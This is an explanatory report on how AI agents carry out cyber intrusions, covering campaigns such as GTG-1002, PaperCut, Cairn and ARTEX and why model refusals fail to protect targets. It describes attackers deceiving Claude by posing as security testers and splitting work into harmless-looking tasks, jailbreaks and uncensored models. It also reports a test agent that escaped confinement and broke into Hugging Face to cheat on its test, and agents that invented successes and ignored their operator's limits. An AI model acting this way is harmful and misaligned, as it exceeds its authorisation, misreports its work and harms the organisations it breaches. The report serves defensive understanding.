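# How firms defend against and detect hostile AI systems built by foreign or rival developers

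## What kinds of AI system a firm may face, and how an AI agent carries out an attack

An intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's computers, usually for theft, extortion or spying. For decades, people carried out intrusions by typing commands or writing scripts that ran the same commands against every target. Since 2025, AI developers and security companies have documented intrusions in which an AI agent chose and performed many of the steps. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that software connects to tools and runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. The targeted firm does not control the model. The model's developer may be in another country or be a competitor, and its built-in restrictions may not be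 working.

### The parts of an AI-run attack

An attack by an AI agent has five parts. A human operator sets the goal. A model does the reasoning. A harness, which is the software around the model, supplies tools, memory and standing instructions. The tools include scanners that look for exposed machines, programs that crack passwords, and exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw (a vulnerability) in someone else's software. Servers run the model, launch the attack and often relay traffic to hide where the attack started.

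These parts can come from different makers and countries. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to study one set-up, active in May 2026, in unusual detail because the attacker's agent accidentally exposed its working files to the internet. The operator lived in Zhuhai, China, and sent instructions over the messaging app Telegram. The model came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the harness was an open-source project called Hermes Agent, and the exploits came from public pages on GitHub. GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reported that a probably Russian-speaking operator ran a DeepSeek model inside Codex, the harness of the American company OpenAI, in the PaperCut campaign of August and September 2026. A defender therefore cannot identify the model or the operator from the harness alone.

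One attack can also use several models. Deepwatch, a security vendor, describes a suspected Chinese campaign in which DeepSeek did the reasoning and Claude Code, the coding agent of the American developer Anthropic, carried out the commands. Deepwatch's account relies on other people's reporting. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study how to detect such agents, cite an attack on the Mexican government that combined Claude Code with an OpenAI model. When an attacker splits the work this way, each provider sees only part of the attack, which may look harmless.

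### Where an attacker gets a model that does not refuse

Most developers train their models to refuse requests for help with crime, and many add filters around the model. An unrestricted model is one that in practice does not refuse attack tasks. Attackers get such models in different ways, and the method determines who, if anyone, can switch the model off.

Some open-weight models have weak safeguards to begin with. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and alter. Unit 42 concluded that the operator it investigated settled on DeepSeek because the model had minimal safety controls. If an attacker runs such a model on private machines, no provider can watch or stop it. This operator instead sent requests to DeepSeek's own servers, where the company could in principle have noticed them.

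Other open-weight models refuse harmful requests when first released, but someone then alters their parameters to remove the refusals. Cisco Talos, the network company's threat research group, studied logs that attackers had left on their own machines. It found that one attacker had given up on a censored model and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task without refusing.

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can monitor users and cut them off. Attackers get around this by lying or by stealing access. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how GTG-1002, a group Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored, deceived Claude. The operators claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms, and their software split the attack into small tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic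 banned the accounts as it found them over ten days, but by then a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. Other attackers try to steal access. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that GreyNoise logged 91,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between October 2025 and January 2026. Some of the attackers were looking for badly configured intermediary servers through which they could use commercial models at someone else's expense. The figure counts attempts and does not show how many led to an intrusion elsewhere.

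The last kind of system a firm may face is an agent that a developer is testing. Developers measure how well their models can hack, and they relax the models' safeguards during these tests so that the models don't refuse. In July 2026, an agent in such a test at OpenAI escaped its confinement and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

"Foreign" describes where a developer is located and does not establish that the developer is hostile or that its model lacks safeguards. GTG-1002 was a Chinese group using an American model. The agent that Unit 42 studied had a Chinese operator, ran on a Chinese model, and spent its autonomous phase attacking machines in China. After an American laboratory's agent broke into Hugging Face, the company analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, because the commercial hosted models it tried first blocked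 the work.

### Malicious agents and rogue agents

A malicious agent is one that a person directs to attack others. A rogue agent exceeds the task or limits set by its own operator, as the OpenAI agent did when it attacked Hugging Face. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the victim's reconstruction, in which the agent inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to its test and broke in to cheat. Nobody had picked Hugging Face as a target. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent may therefore attack a firm as a shortcut to something else, because the firm holds a single useful credential or trusted connection. Firms that think they have little worth stealing may still be attacked for this reason.

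An agent can be malicious and also exceed its authorised boundaries, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues treat these as separate questions. In the PaperCut campaign, for example, the operator had listed 28 countries to avoid, but the agents broke into organisations in several of them.

The target should handle either kind as unauthorised access. A stolen password needs replacing whatever the thief intended, and the victim usually cannot tell the two kinds apart during the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew the source, wrongly suggested that the model was either a hosted one that someone had tricked or an unrestricted open-weight one. Sophos, a security company, argues that it matters little whether a human or an AI is carrying out the attack, since the same signals catch both and only the pace differs. Elastic likewise matched the stages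 of the Hugging Face intrusion to behaviour that its existing detection rules cover. Both companies sell such detection, and Elastic did its matching after the event, so this does not prove that the rules would have stopped the attack in time.

Once a firm has removed the agent, it starts to matter whether the operator intended the attack. An operator whose agent went rogue probably wants it stopped too and may have complete logs of what it did, while one who intended the attack may try again.

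### An intrusion, stage by stage

Defenders divide intrusions into stages because each stage leaves different telemetry, meaning the logs and measurements that computers, networks and accounts produce. One of the most detailed public records of an AI agent carrying out an attack comes from an intrusion on 10 May 2026, captured by researchers at the security company Sysdig. Clark (2026) timed it to the second in *AI agent at the wheel*. Clark finds signs of an agent in what happened after entry, but a script could have carried out the entry itself.

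During **reconnaissance**, the agent decides which software products are worth attacking and finds machines that run them. Unit 42's agent used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 25,209 Chinese systems running a workflow program called n8n. It sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three running a vulnerable version. The search left no trace at the targets because it queried FOFA's index. The probes left short requests from an unfamiliar address in the web servers' logs, but any public server receives many such requests every day.

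**Entry** means getting a first machine to run the attacker's commands. The agent chooses a vulnerability that fits the machine and judges from the response whether the attempt worked. In the Sysdig case, the attacker got in through a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser, and the first command ran one second after the first outside connection. Afterwards, a defender can find a connection to a function that outsiders should not be using, followed by a web program starting commands it does not normally run. In the GTG-1002 campaign, a person still had to approve this step. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building and using an exploit, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

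**Credential theft** comes next. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove who they are, and an intruder who holds valid ones no longer needs a vulnerability. Half a minute after the first command, the Sysdig intruder was reading the files where programs commonly store credentials, and it took two keys to the victim's cloud account. To decide which of the account's stored secrets to take, the agent requested a list of them. Twenty seconds later it fetched an entry that held a login key for another server. The first machine can record which files a process opens, and the cloud provider's audit log records each use of a key. In this case the attacker spread 12 requests over 11 internet addresses in 22 seconds, which defeats a rule that counts requests per address, though a rule that counts addresses per key could detect it.

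**Lateral movement** means moving from the first compromised machine to others. The agent decides which credential to try on which system; in the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude worked this out without human direction. In the Sysdig case, the key opened a gateway server that staff use to reach internal machines, and the agent ran eight parallel sessions on it from six addresses. Such logins succeed, so they raise no error, but defenders can look for a valid key being used from places and at a rate that its owner never would. On Windows networks, intruders usually seek a domain administrator account, which has full control over the organisation's network. An attacker who leaves software on the compromised machines also needs a channel for directing it, known as command and control, and defenders can look for the connections this software makes to the outside.

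**Data theft** is the last stage of the attack. The agent found a file on the gateway that contained a database password. It used the password to list the database's tables, copied the one named "credential" eight seconds later, and then requested six tables in a single query. GTG-1002's agents also sorted their stolen data by intelligence value, and a person approved the final selection. Database logs can show reads of whole tables where the application normally looks up single records, and network logs can show the data leaving. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to read stolen material inside the victim's network and send out only what matters, which would leave much less traffic to notice.

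Clark says the whole chain took under an hour, but his timestamps add up to about 69 minutes. The stolen cloud keys were unused for most of that time. The gateway and database steps together took 113 seconds.

### What changes when software makes the decisions

Every technique in that sequence is older than language models, but an agent now decides what to do after each step, and the most visible effect is speed. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of GTG-1002's tactical work, at several operations per second when busiest, and in the PaperCut campaign agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. An analyst who opens an alert the next morning is too late to interrupt a theft that takes two minutes. Some of the claims about speed are loose, though. Unit 42 says its agent compressed hundreds of hours of manual target analysis into minutes, which seems generous for work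 that ended in probes of about 40 addresses.

AI agents also let attackers pursue more targets at once. A skilled human can handle only a few intrusions at a time, so even well-funded groups have had to choose among targets. GTG-1002 went after roughly 30 organisations, and its agents kept a separate working record for each.

The evidence on cost is mostly argument. Clark reasons that an attacker who once had to pay for engineering time to prepare each new kind of target now pays for computing time to run the model. GTG-1002 fits this, since it relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available tools and put its own effort into connecting them. But neither Clark nor the account of GTG-1002 gives a price. Unit 42 suspects that its agent narrowed the target list to save on computing, which would mean that running a model still costs enough to shape an attack.

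An agent's ability to adapt after failure may matter most to a defender. A script that meets a missing file or an unexpected login page stops or falls back on the alternatives its author foresaw. Worms and other conventional automated attacks behave the same way everywhere, so a single patch or detection rule can stop every instance of an attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that defenders lose this advantage against agents that adjust at every step. When the first vulnerability that Unit 42's agent tried led nowhere, the agent surveyed ten families of products, compared how widely they were used and how severe their known flaws were, and moved on to n8n. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* reports that the PaperCut tooling could process up to 200 targets at once, and that a file recovered from it sorted 291 failed targets by the cause of failure so that the next attempt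 could address the cause.

An AI agent can persist and still fail. In 2025, Claude often overstated its findings to GTG-1002's operators and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so people had to check everything. Mittelsteadt and colleagues believe the problem is fading quickly, though their evidence comes from the quality of AI-written bug reports, not from intrusions. The agent in Unit 42's case did not break into anything on its own, while the same operator, working by hand, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. The agent failed because its targets had set up their n8n software to require a login for the forms it needed to reach.

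## Intrusions recorded in 2025 and 2026

Apart from those by agents that escaped laboratory tests, the recorded attacks differ most in how much the operator left to the model. In one campaign, a person ran the tools and used AI to plan and write code. In others, the person typed little more than a domain name and a goal, then came back later to look at the results. Investigators or victims confirmed some of the reported results, but others appear only in an agent's own log.

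### GTG-1002 and FortiGate

Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign on 13 November 2025. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says it was apparently the first espionage campaign that AI ran largely by itself. The operators' harness ran several copies of Claude Code in groups. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), which draws on Anthropic's report, the operators approved each break-in, decided whether to use stolen credentials for lateral movement, and approved the final selection of data. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports four to six such decisions per target. Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work is therefore a share of operations and does not measure how much depended on those decisions.

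Claude ran on Anthropic's servers, so the company could see directly what the operators requested and what the model did. But all the figures come from Anthropic, and the news accounts repeat them without adding evidence.

The FortiGate campaign of early 2026 reached far more systems, and its operator did much more of the work by hand. FortiGate devices are firewalls between a company's network and the internet. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group looking for money. Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker got into more than 600 devices in over 55 countries without exploiting any flaw in them. The owners had left the administration pages open to the internet, and the attacker tried commonly reused passwords on accounts protected only by a password.

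Amazon found that the attacker used models from at least two commercial providers, which it does not name. Amazon does not describe an agent running in a loop. The attacker used one model to plan attacks and write tools, and turned to the second when stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker gave the second model a complete map of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines. The attacker had more trouble carrying out the plans, and could not debug an exploit or improvise. Attempts failed where victims had patched their services or closed the necessary ports, and the attacker moved on to easier targets.

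Amazon knows this because the attacker left attack plans, victims' settings and source code unprotected on a public server. The attacker took complete credential databases from several organisations' Windows networks and tried to get into their backup servers, which extortionists often disable before they encrypt a victim's data. The 600 devices probably belong to fewer than 600 organisations, since some seem to have had several devices compromised.

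### PaperCut

PaperCut is software that organisations use to track and charge for printing. Self-hosted versions run by default with the highest privileges on a Windows server, which is usually part of the organisation's Windows network, so an intruder who breaks in is well placed to reach other computers on that network. On 27 August 2026 PaperCut's maker published an advisory about two flaws that together let an outsider run commands without logging in.

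Four days later an attacker began working on them. GreyNoise had been watching the attacker's server since July and could time the campaign almost to the second. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August the attacker created an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory and copies of PaperCut from before and after the fix. Comparing the two copies shows what the fix changed, and therefore where the flaws were. By late afternoon the agents had built a practice network with its own PaperCut server. They broke into a real organisation in Australia just under four hours after the start, and had a domain administrator account there about two hours later.

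The mass attack began at 08:30 the next morning, when hundreds of agents running on DeepSeek inside Codex started working through a second server. They broke into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 within an hour, and had compromised more than 223 PaperCut systems by midnight. By the last break-in, on the afternoon of 2 September, the attacker had compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations that GreyNoise could name, in 48 countries. Almost half of the installations, 204, were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base.

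The agents harvested credentials at 280 of the 440 installations and took deeper system or network secrets from 147, but they became domain administrator at only 12 organisations. This took them between five and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at a high school in the United States. Their success depended on weaknesses at the victim organisations. Some had not patched two flaws from 2021, and others ran PaperCut on the server that controls the Windows network or under an account that already had full control of the network.

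The operator did not follow up every break-in, so some organisations may be outside the figure of 12 only because nobody tried to go further. The count itself may also be slightly low, because GreyNoise's timeline includes the Australian organisation where the agents first became domain administrator, but its table by country lists none for Australia.

At least one organisation kept the agents out because its server was behind a Cloudflare web application firewall, which inspects and filters requests before they reach a web program. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still matters against attackers with AI.

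The agents did not fully respect the operator's list of 28 countries to avoid, which came from earlier campaigns and began with Russia, China and Hong Kong. GreyNoise's figures include 20 compromised installations in eight of the listed countries, including nine in South Africa, five in Brazil and one in China. GreyNoise does not know why the agents deviated. Errors in the free database that matched internet addresses to countries could explain some of the cases. The working files that Blackpoint Cyber recovered contain a later instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists. All four were already on the original list, so the operator may have been repeating an order the agents had not followed. A firm in a country the operator meant to avoid could therefore still be compromised.

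Neither GreyNoise nor Blackpoint estimates how much of the work people did. The agents stopped once on the first afternoon to ask permission to continue, and Blackpoint's files show a user interrupting a long scan and asking for specific tasks. Between these interventions, the agents wrote the tools, sorted the targets and fixed at least one bug in their own code during the attack. The evidence is better than for most campaigns because Blackpoint reached the same server by a different route, starting from a break-in it had contained for a customer. GreyNoise saw no ransom demand and does not know whether the operator meant to use the access or hand it to others.

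### Cairn and Operation Snowball

Cairn is an open-source harness whose developer presents it as a general problem-solving engine. After each action, it records the result as a new fact for the model to build on. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) documents attackers using Cairn for spying. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, one operator or a small team ran 25 operations in August and September 2026 against at least 19 organisations. Seven were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. The total could be higher because the researchers could not match every operation to a target, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions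 at 10 Organizations* (2026).

Thirteen of the operations ran on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, eight on DeepSeek V4 Flash and four on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The operator seems to have switched to Pro for second attempts on targets where Flash had failed. Operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours, and many started from a domain name and one line of instruction. Some started with more information. The task targeting a semiconductor equipment supplier, for example, included the addresses of its remote-access gateways and shared passwords for several sites, which someone must have gathered beforehand.

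Unit 42 found that the attackers broke into or took data from ten organisations. At an industry standards body, they guessed dozens of working passwords and overwrote a live ballot document. At a semiconductor company, they created new administrator accounts. Cairn's log recorded access to more than a million member records at an American teachers' union. This is the largest number in the report, but it is less certain because the log entry does not establish how many records left the union's systems.

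Other attackers also use Cairn. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that four security companies documented it in about two months. One of them, Gambit Security, traced a group that combined Cairn with two other harnesses, Hermes and Strix. The group used them to compromise at least 27 companies, many of them online shops, and steal more than 600,000 unexpired payment card records. Another company, NorForge, found more than 20 Cairn control panels open to the internet and tied them to three groups that were after money. A victim therefore can't tell from the use of Cairn alone whether the attackers are spies or thieves.

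In Operation Snowball, the operator handed a whole intrusion to an AI system and checked in occasionally. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Malbear Labs, a security research group, found the attacker's working directory during a routine search and published its findings on 8 November 2026. A custom harness running on DeepSeek Flash had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that the provider hosted. The operator sent brief messages such as "Go on" and "Stop", but also specified which part of the network to attack and put three machines off limits.

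The agent entered through a flaw in a Cisco telephone system that Cisco had fixed in August, then used flaws dating from 2013 and 2020 to get further. Security software on one machine blocked its attempt to gain higher privileges, so the agent tried something else without being told to. When the defences blocked a program it was using to relay traffic, it wrote a replacement. The blocks did not end the attack, but each one probably gave the defenders another alert to act on.

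Malbear's evidence is more than 70 session transcripts and the agent's own reports. According to those reports, the agent reached subscribers' billing records, as well as millions of patient records in a database that still had its default password. It is unclear from Malbear's account whether Malbear checked any of this with the victims, whether the agent removed the data or only prepared to, and whether all 13 hosted organisations were breached. Since Claude invented some of its successes in the GTG-1002 campaign, a firm that finds a report by an agent should treat it as a list of places to inspect.

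The division of work between people and AI varied in two further cases. CyberScoop reports that suspected Chinese hackers used open-source models in an attack on Taiwan's government that the Israeli company Dream called "near-autonomous", and took more than 2,500 personnel records. In a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, people broke in manually and installed an AI agent two weeks later. The agent took three to four days to reach domain administrator accounts, including about five hours mapping the network. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, gives these timings from the security company Kaspersky.

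### ARTEX

ARTEX is another open-source harness, and attackers began using it within weeks of its release in July 2026. Its main agent divides an intrusion among planner agents and worker agents, which share a record of what they have learned. ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to American or Chinese ones.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, which quotes the alert, attackers had used the tool since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, manufacturers and others, and it allowed people "with minimal technical expertise" to attack several targets at once. On the attackers' own ARTEX installations, the FBI found mostly Chinese models, and DeepSeek's Flash family was by far the most common. It attributed this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when an operator presents the work as security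 testing. The alert also cites a count by the security company Censys of more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, so the figure measures how far the tool has spread rather than the number of attacks.

The developer, who used the name Autumn-27, published ARTEX for authorised security testing and withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse. The news site The Record identified him as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, and reported that he denied responsibility for crimes others committed with the tool. Withdrawing the code had little effect because copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO stayed in circulation.

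Security companies described three large ARTEX campaigns in October. The first, against South Korean financial firms, has the best evidence of harm because the victims reported it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, Shinhan Bank reported that the attacker obtained data on 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000. The security company CrowdStrike found the attacker's session histories and settings in open directories. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI, in additional Claude Code sessions. The attacker also used Claude to look for Telegram groups that might buy the data.

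Microsoft attributes the second campaign to a group it calls Storm-0940, which compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores backups for other companies' customers. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that in several cases the group gained privileged cloud access less than three hours after choosing a target. According to the FBI, the compromise gave access to more than 2,250 tenants, which are customers' separate areas within a cloud service. But Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), a weaker source, cites Microsoft as saying that the group tried to sign in to that many. If that wording is right, the group could have reached the data of far fewer customers.

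The third campaign has the same problem. CrowdStrike attributes it to Vapor Panda, a group it has tracked since 2021, which started using ARTEX on 17 October. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that over the next 11 days Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations. According to the same source, CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of them were compromised, but that figure includes cases where it had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did after getting in at nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return.

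Vapor Panda's agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. At busy times they issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person typing can issue about 40 at most. The operator still intervened often enough to matter, for example by telling the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's own security software. Zorz recounts that, in an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a directory file from 2022 that contained authentication keys. Apparently nobody had changed the keys since, and the agent used them to read staff mailboxes. It then reached the internal network with another key, which the operator traced to an email leak in May 2024. The agents worked quickly, but this intrusion depended on material stolen years earlier.

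On 4 December 2026 the New York Times, citing American officials, reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using ARTEX to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. This is the most serious allegation about ARTEX and the one with the least public evidence. The Reuters summary, published in Khaleej Times as *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), includes no technical evidence, model name or count of compromised machines. The FBI and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, declined to comment.

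| Campaign | Model and harness | What people did | Targets | Confirmed results | Claimed or uncertain | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude; Claude Code | Four to six decisions per target | About 30 organisations | A handful of intrusions | Some findings that Claude overstated or invented | The model provider's own records |
| FortiGate, January to February 2026 | At least two commercial models; no agent harness described | Ran the tools | Devices with exposed administration pages | Over 600 devices; several full credential databases | Whether extortion was the aim | Attacker's exposed files |
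| PaperCut, August to September 2026 | DeepSeek; Codex | Set the task, interrupted and redirected it | Exposed PaperCut servers | 440 installations; domain administrator at 12 organisations | What the access was for | Attacker's server, which two companies studied separately |
| Cairn espionage, August to September 2026 | GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4; Cairn | Named target and goal; sometimes supplied passwords | At least 19 organisations | Access or data at 10 | Over a million union member records | One company's analysis, partly from the harness's logs |
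| Operation Snowball, 2026 | DeepSeek Flash; custom | Brief messages and a few limits | A telecommunications provider and 13 organisations it hosted | No published confirmation from a victim | Billing records and millions of patient records | Agent's transcripts and reports |
| South Korean finance, September to October 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash; ARTEX and Claude Code | Directed the work and looked for buyers | Financial firms | Data on about 65,000 people at two banks | Total number of firms | Attacker's files and the banks' reports |
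| Storm-0940, 2026 | ARTEX | Not quantified | Backup service and its customers | Compromise of the service | Access to 2,250 customer tenants | Microsoft's investigation |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | DeepSeek and an unidentified model; ARTEX | Instructions at decision points; old stolen keys | Over 200 organisations | Activity after entry at nine | About 140 compromised | Recovered transcripts |

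Unit 42 reported that the operator from Zhuhai stole data three times and gained access to 11 servers. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes that the same report later counts only three confirmed successes among more than 460 targets, without explaining the difference.

### Who was behind the attacks

Investigators connect only some of these campaigns to a government. Anthropic called GTG-1002 state-sponsored, and Microsoft describes Storm-0940 as aligned with the Chinese state. CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda "China-nexus", a looser term for groups that security companies link to China without necessarily establishing who directs them. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the Cairn operations it studied were intelligence collection of the same kind. Beijing routinely denies such accusations, and the Chinese embassy in Washington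 did not immediately respond to Reuters about the December report.

In the other cases, investigators know at most the attacker's language or region. The FortiGate attacker kept notes in Russian, and GreyNoise describes the PaperCut operator only as "likely Russian-speaking". Malbear considered Operation Snowball consistent with an operator of Chinese origin but did not link it to a state. CrowdStrike judged that the attacker of the South Korean firms was a Chinese speaker motivated by money, and probably an individual. Kaspersky's clues were Chinese comments in the scripts and a control server that was restarted mostly during business hours.

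Such clues are weaker when the attacker uses tools built by someone else. ARTEX has a Chinese developer, but anyone can run a copy, so Chinese text on a server may come from the software rather than the attacker. The choice of model is even weaker evidence of an attacker's origin, as GTG-1002's use of Claude shows.

### More attacks or more complex ones

Unit 42 concluded from the Cairn operations that AI had raised the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity. The attackers relied on weak and default passwords, faulty login checks, exposed cloud services and old published flaws. Unit 42 therefore believes firms can still protect themselves by patching, securing their accounts and exposing fewer systems.

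Most of the other campaigns also relied on known methods. The FortiGate attacker needed only reused passwords, and the agent in Operation Snowball used a 13-year-old flaw to get deeper into the network. Blackpoint concluded that AI mainly reduced the human effort needed to develop, debug and retry the PaperCut attack across hundreds of systems. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Korean reporters, in discussing Vapor Panda, that the danger lies in the speed and scale of existing methods, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a later review from Unit 42, also found the agents using standard tools. CrowdStrike's count of attacks by agents rose from about 45 in September to 126 in October, before the month was over, though some of the rise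 may come from better detection.

The best evidence against Unit 42's view involves the same harness. Amazon found a Cairn installation that its operator had left open to the internet, and Help Net Security recounts what the agents did to two universities in East Asia from 8 September. At one university, they spent about 16 hours on a poorly protected database server and made no progress. They collected some 80 real usernames from staff pages and research papers and tried more than 30,000 combinations of name and password over six hours, which also failed. They then found a zero-day, a flaw that nobody had reported and that had no fix, in an open-source program for analysing medical images. They went from studying the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, and in a later session they gained full control of the machine. The operator had supplied a list of addresses and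 a goal, and stepped in for one session.

This weakens Unit 42's advice about patching, since a firm cannot install a fix that does not exist. The universities would have had to rely on the rest of Unit 42's advice and keep the program off the public internet, or run it with fewer privileges so that a break-in gave the intruder less access. But the case does not entirely refute Unit 42. The flaw was of an old and simple kind, in which a program accepts a file name that points outside the folder it should use, and finding it took more persistence than brilliance.

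Agents have also shortened the time a firm has to install a fix after it is published. In the PaperCut campaign, they turned a four-day-old advisory into a working attack in an afternoon. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) summarises a Google report on a set of agents found on an exposed server with Russian comments in its files. The agents compared popular web programs before and after a security fix, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. Google called this the first time it had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation with no human involved. Shortly before, Google's Rohit Nambiar had said in the iTnews report that there was no evidence yet of hacking with humans fully out of the loop. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google's finding covers one part of an intrusion and does not establish that the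 agents obtained that data.

The sample is probably biased towards Unit 42's conclusion. Investigators learned about the FortiGate, PaperCut and Snowball campaigns, the attacks on South Korean firms, Amazon's Cairn case and Google's exploit-writing agents because the operators left their own servers publicly accessible. Operators who make that mistake are likely to be less skilled than those who do not, and more careful operators could be running more complex attacks that do not appear in any of these reports.

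## Why a model's refusals do not protect its target

When a model refuses to help with an attack, only the attacker sees the refusal. The attacker can then try again, switch to another model or alter a copy of the same one, and the targeted firm never learns of it. The firm did not choose the model and cannot change its settings. Safeguards can reduce the number of attacks that reach a firm, but the attacker or the developer decides whether the model has them.

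### Four layers of restriction

Developers and the companies that host models restrict the use of those models in four ways. They train the model to refuse, which puts the restriction into its parameters, so every copy has it until someone alters that copy. They run filters, separate programs that block requests and answers that look prohibited. They monitor accounts over days or weeks and ban customers who break the rules. They also limit who gets access. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), by Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic, describes filters that block work such as ransomware development. It also describes a verification programme for users whose requests could serve either an attacker or a defender.

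The number of layers that remain depends on who runs the model and where.

| Situation | Trained refusals | Filters | Account monitoring | Access limits | Who controls the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes | If the provider runs them | If the provider does it | Set by the provider | The provider |
| Open-weight model on the attacker's machines | Yes, but removable | None | None | None after release | The attacker |
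| Altered open-weight model on the attacker's machines | Mostly gone | None | None | None after release | The attacker |
| Developer's internal test | Sometimes relaxed | Often off | The developer's own logs | Staff and chosen testers | The developer |

An open-weight model can fall into more than one row. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), the Chinese developer of the GLM models, can guard the service it hosts. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that those protections disappear when someone runs the model on their own hardware.

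Like developers, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) relaxes safeguards when it tests models' capabilities. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it ran the American comparison models without their filters but left their trained refusals in place. During such tests, outside firms depend on the model's confinement for protection, and that confinement failed in the Hugging Face case.

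### How often models refuse

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Part of it measured how often the models answered overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model past its refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

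According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the model parameters locally instead of using the developer's service, so the test excluded any filters that DeepSeek applies to its own customers. That is the right test for an attacker with private machines, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek's hosted service would have blocked. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American models to win, and the US commerce secretary called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" when it was announced.

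GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, at first seems to do much better in CAISI's July 2026 report. CAISI wrote 30 requests that each clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks as an agent, each allowing up to 300 turns to build an exploit for a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when nobody describes the work as malicious. This result matters more to a potential victim than the results from the 30 requests, because an agent inside a network mostly performs technical tasks that nobody needs to describe as malicious.

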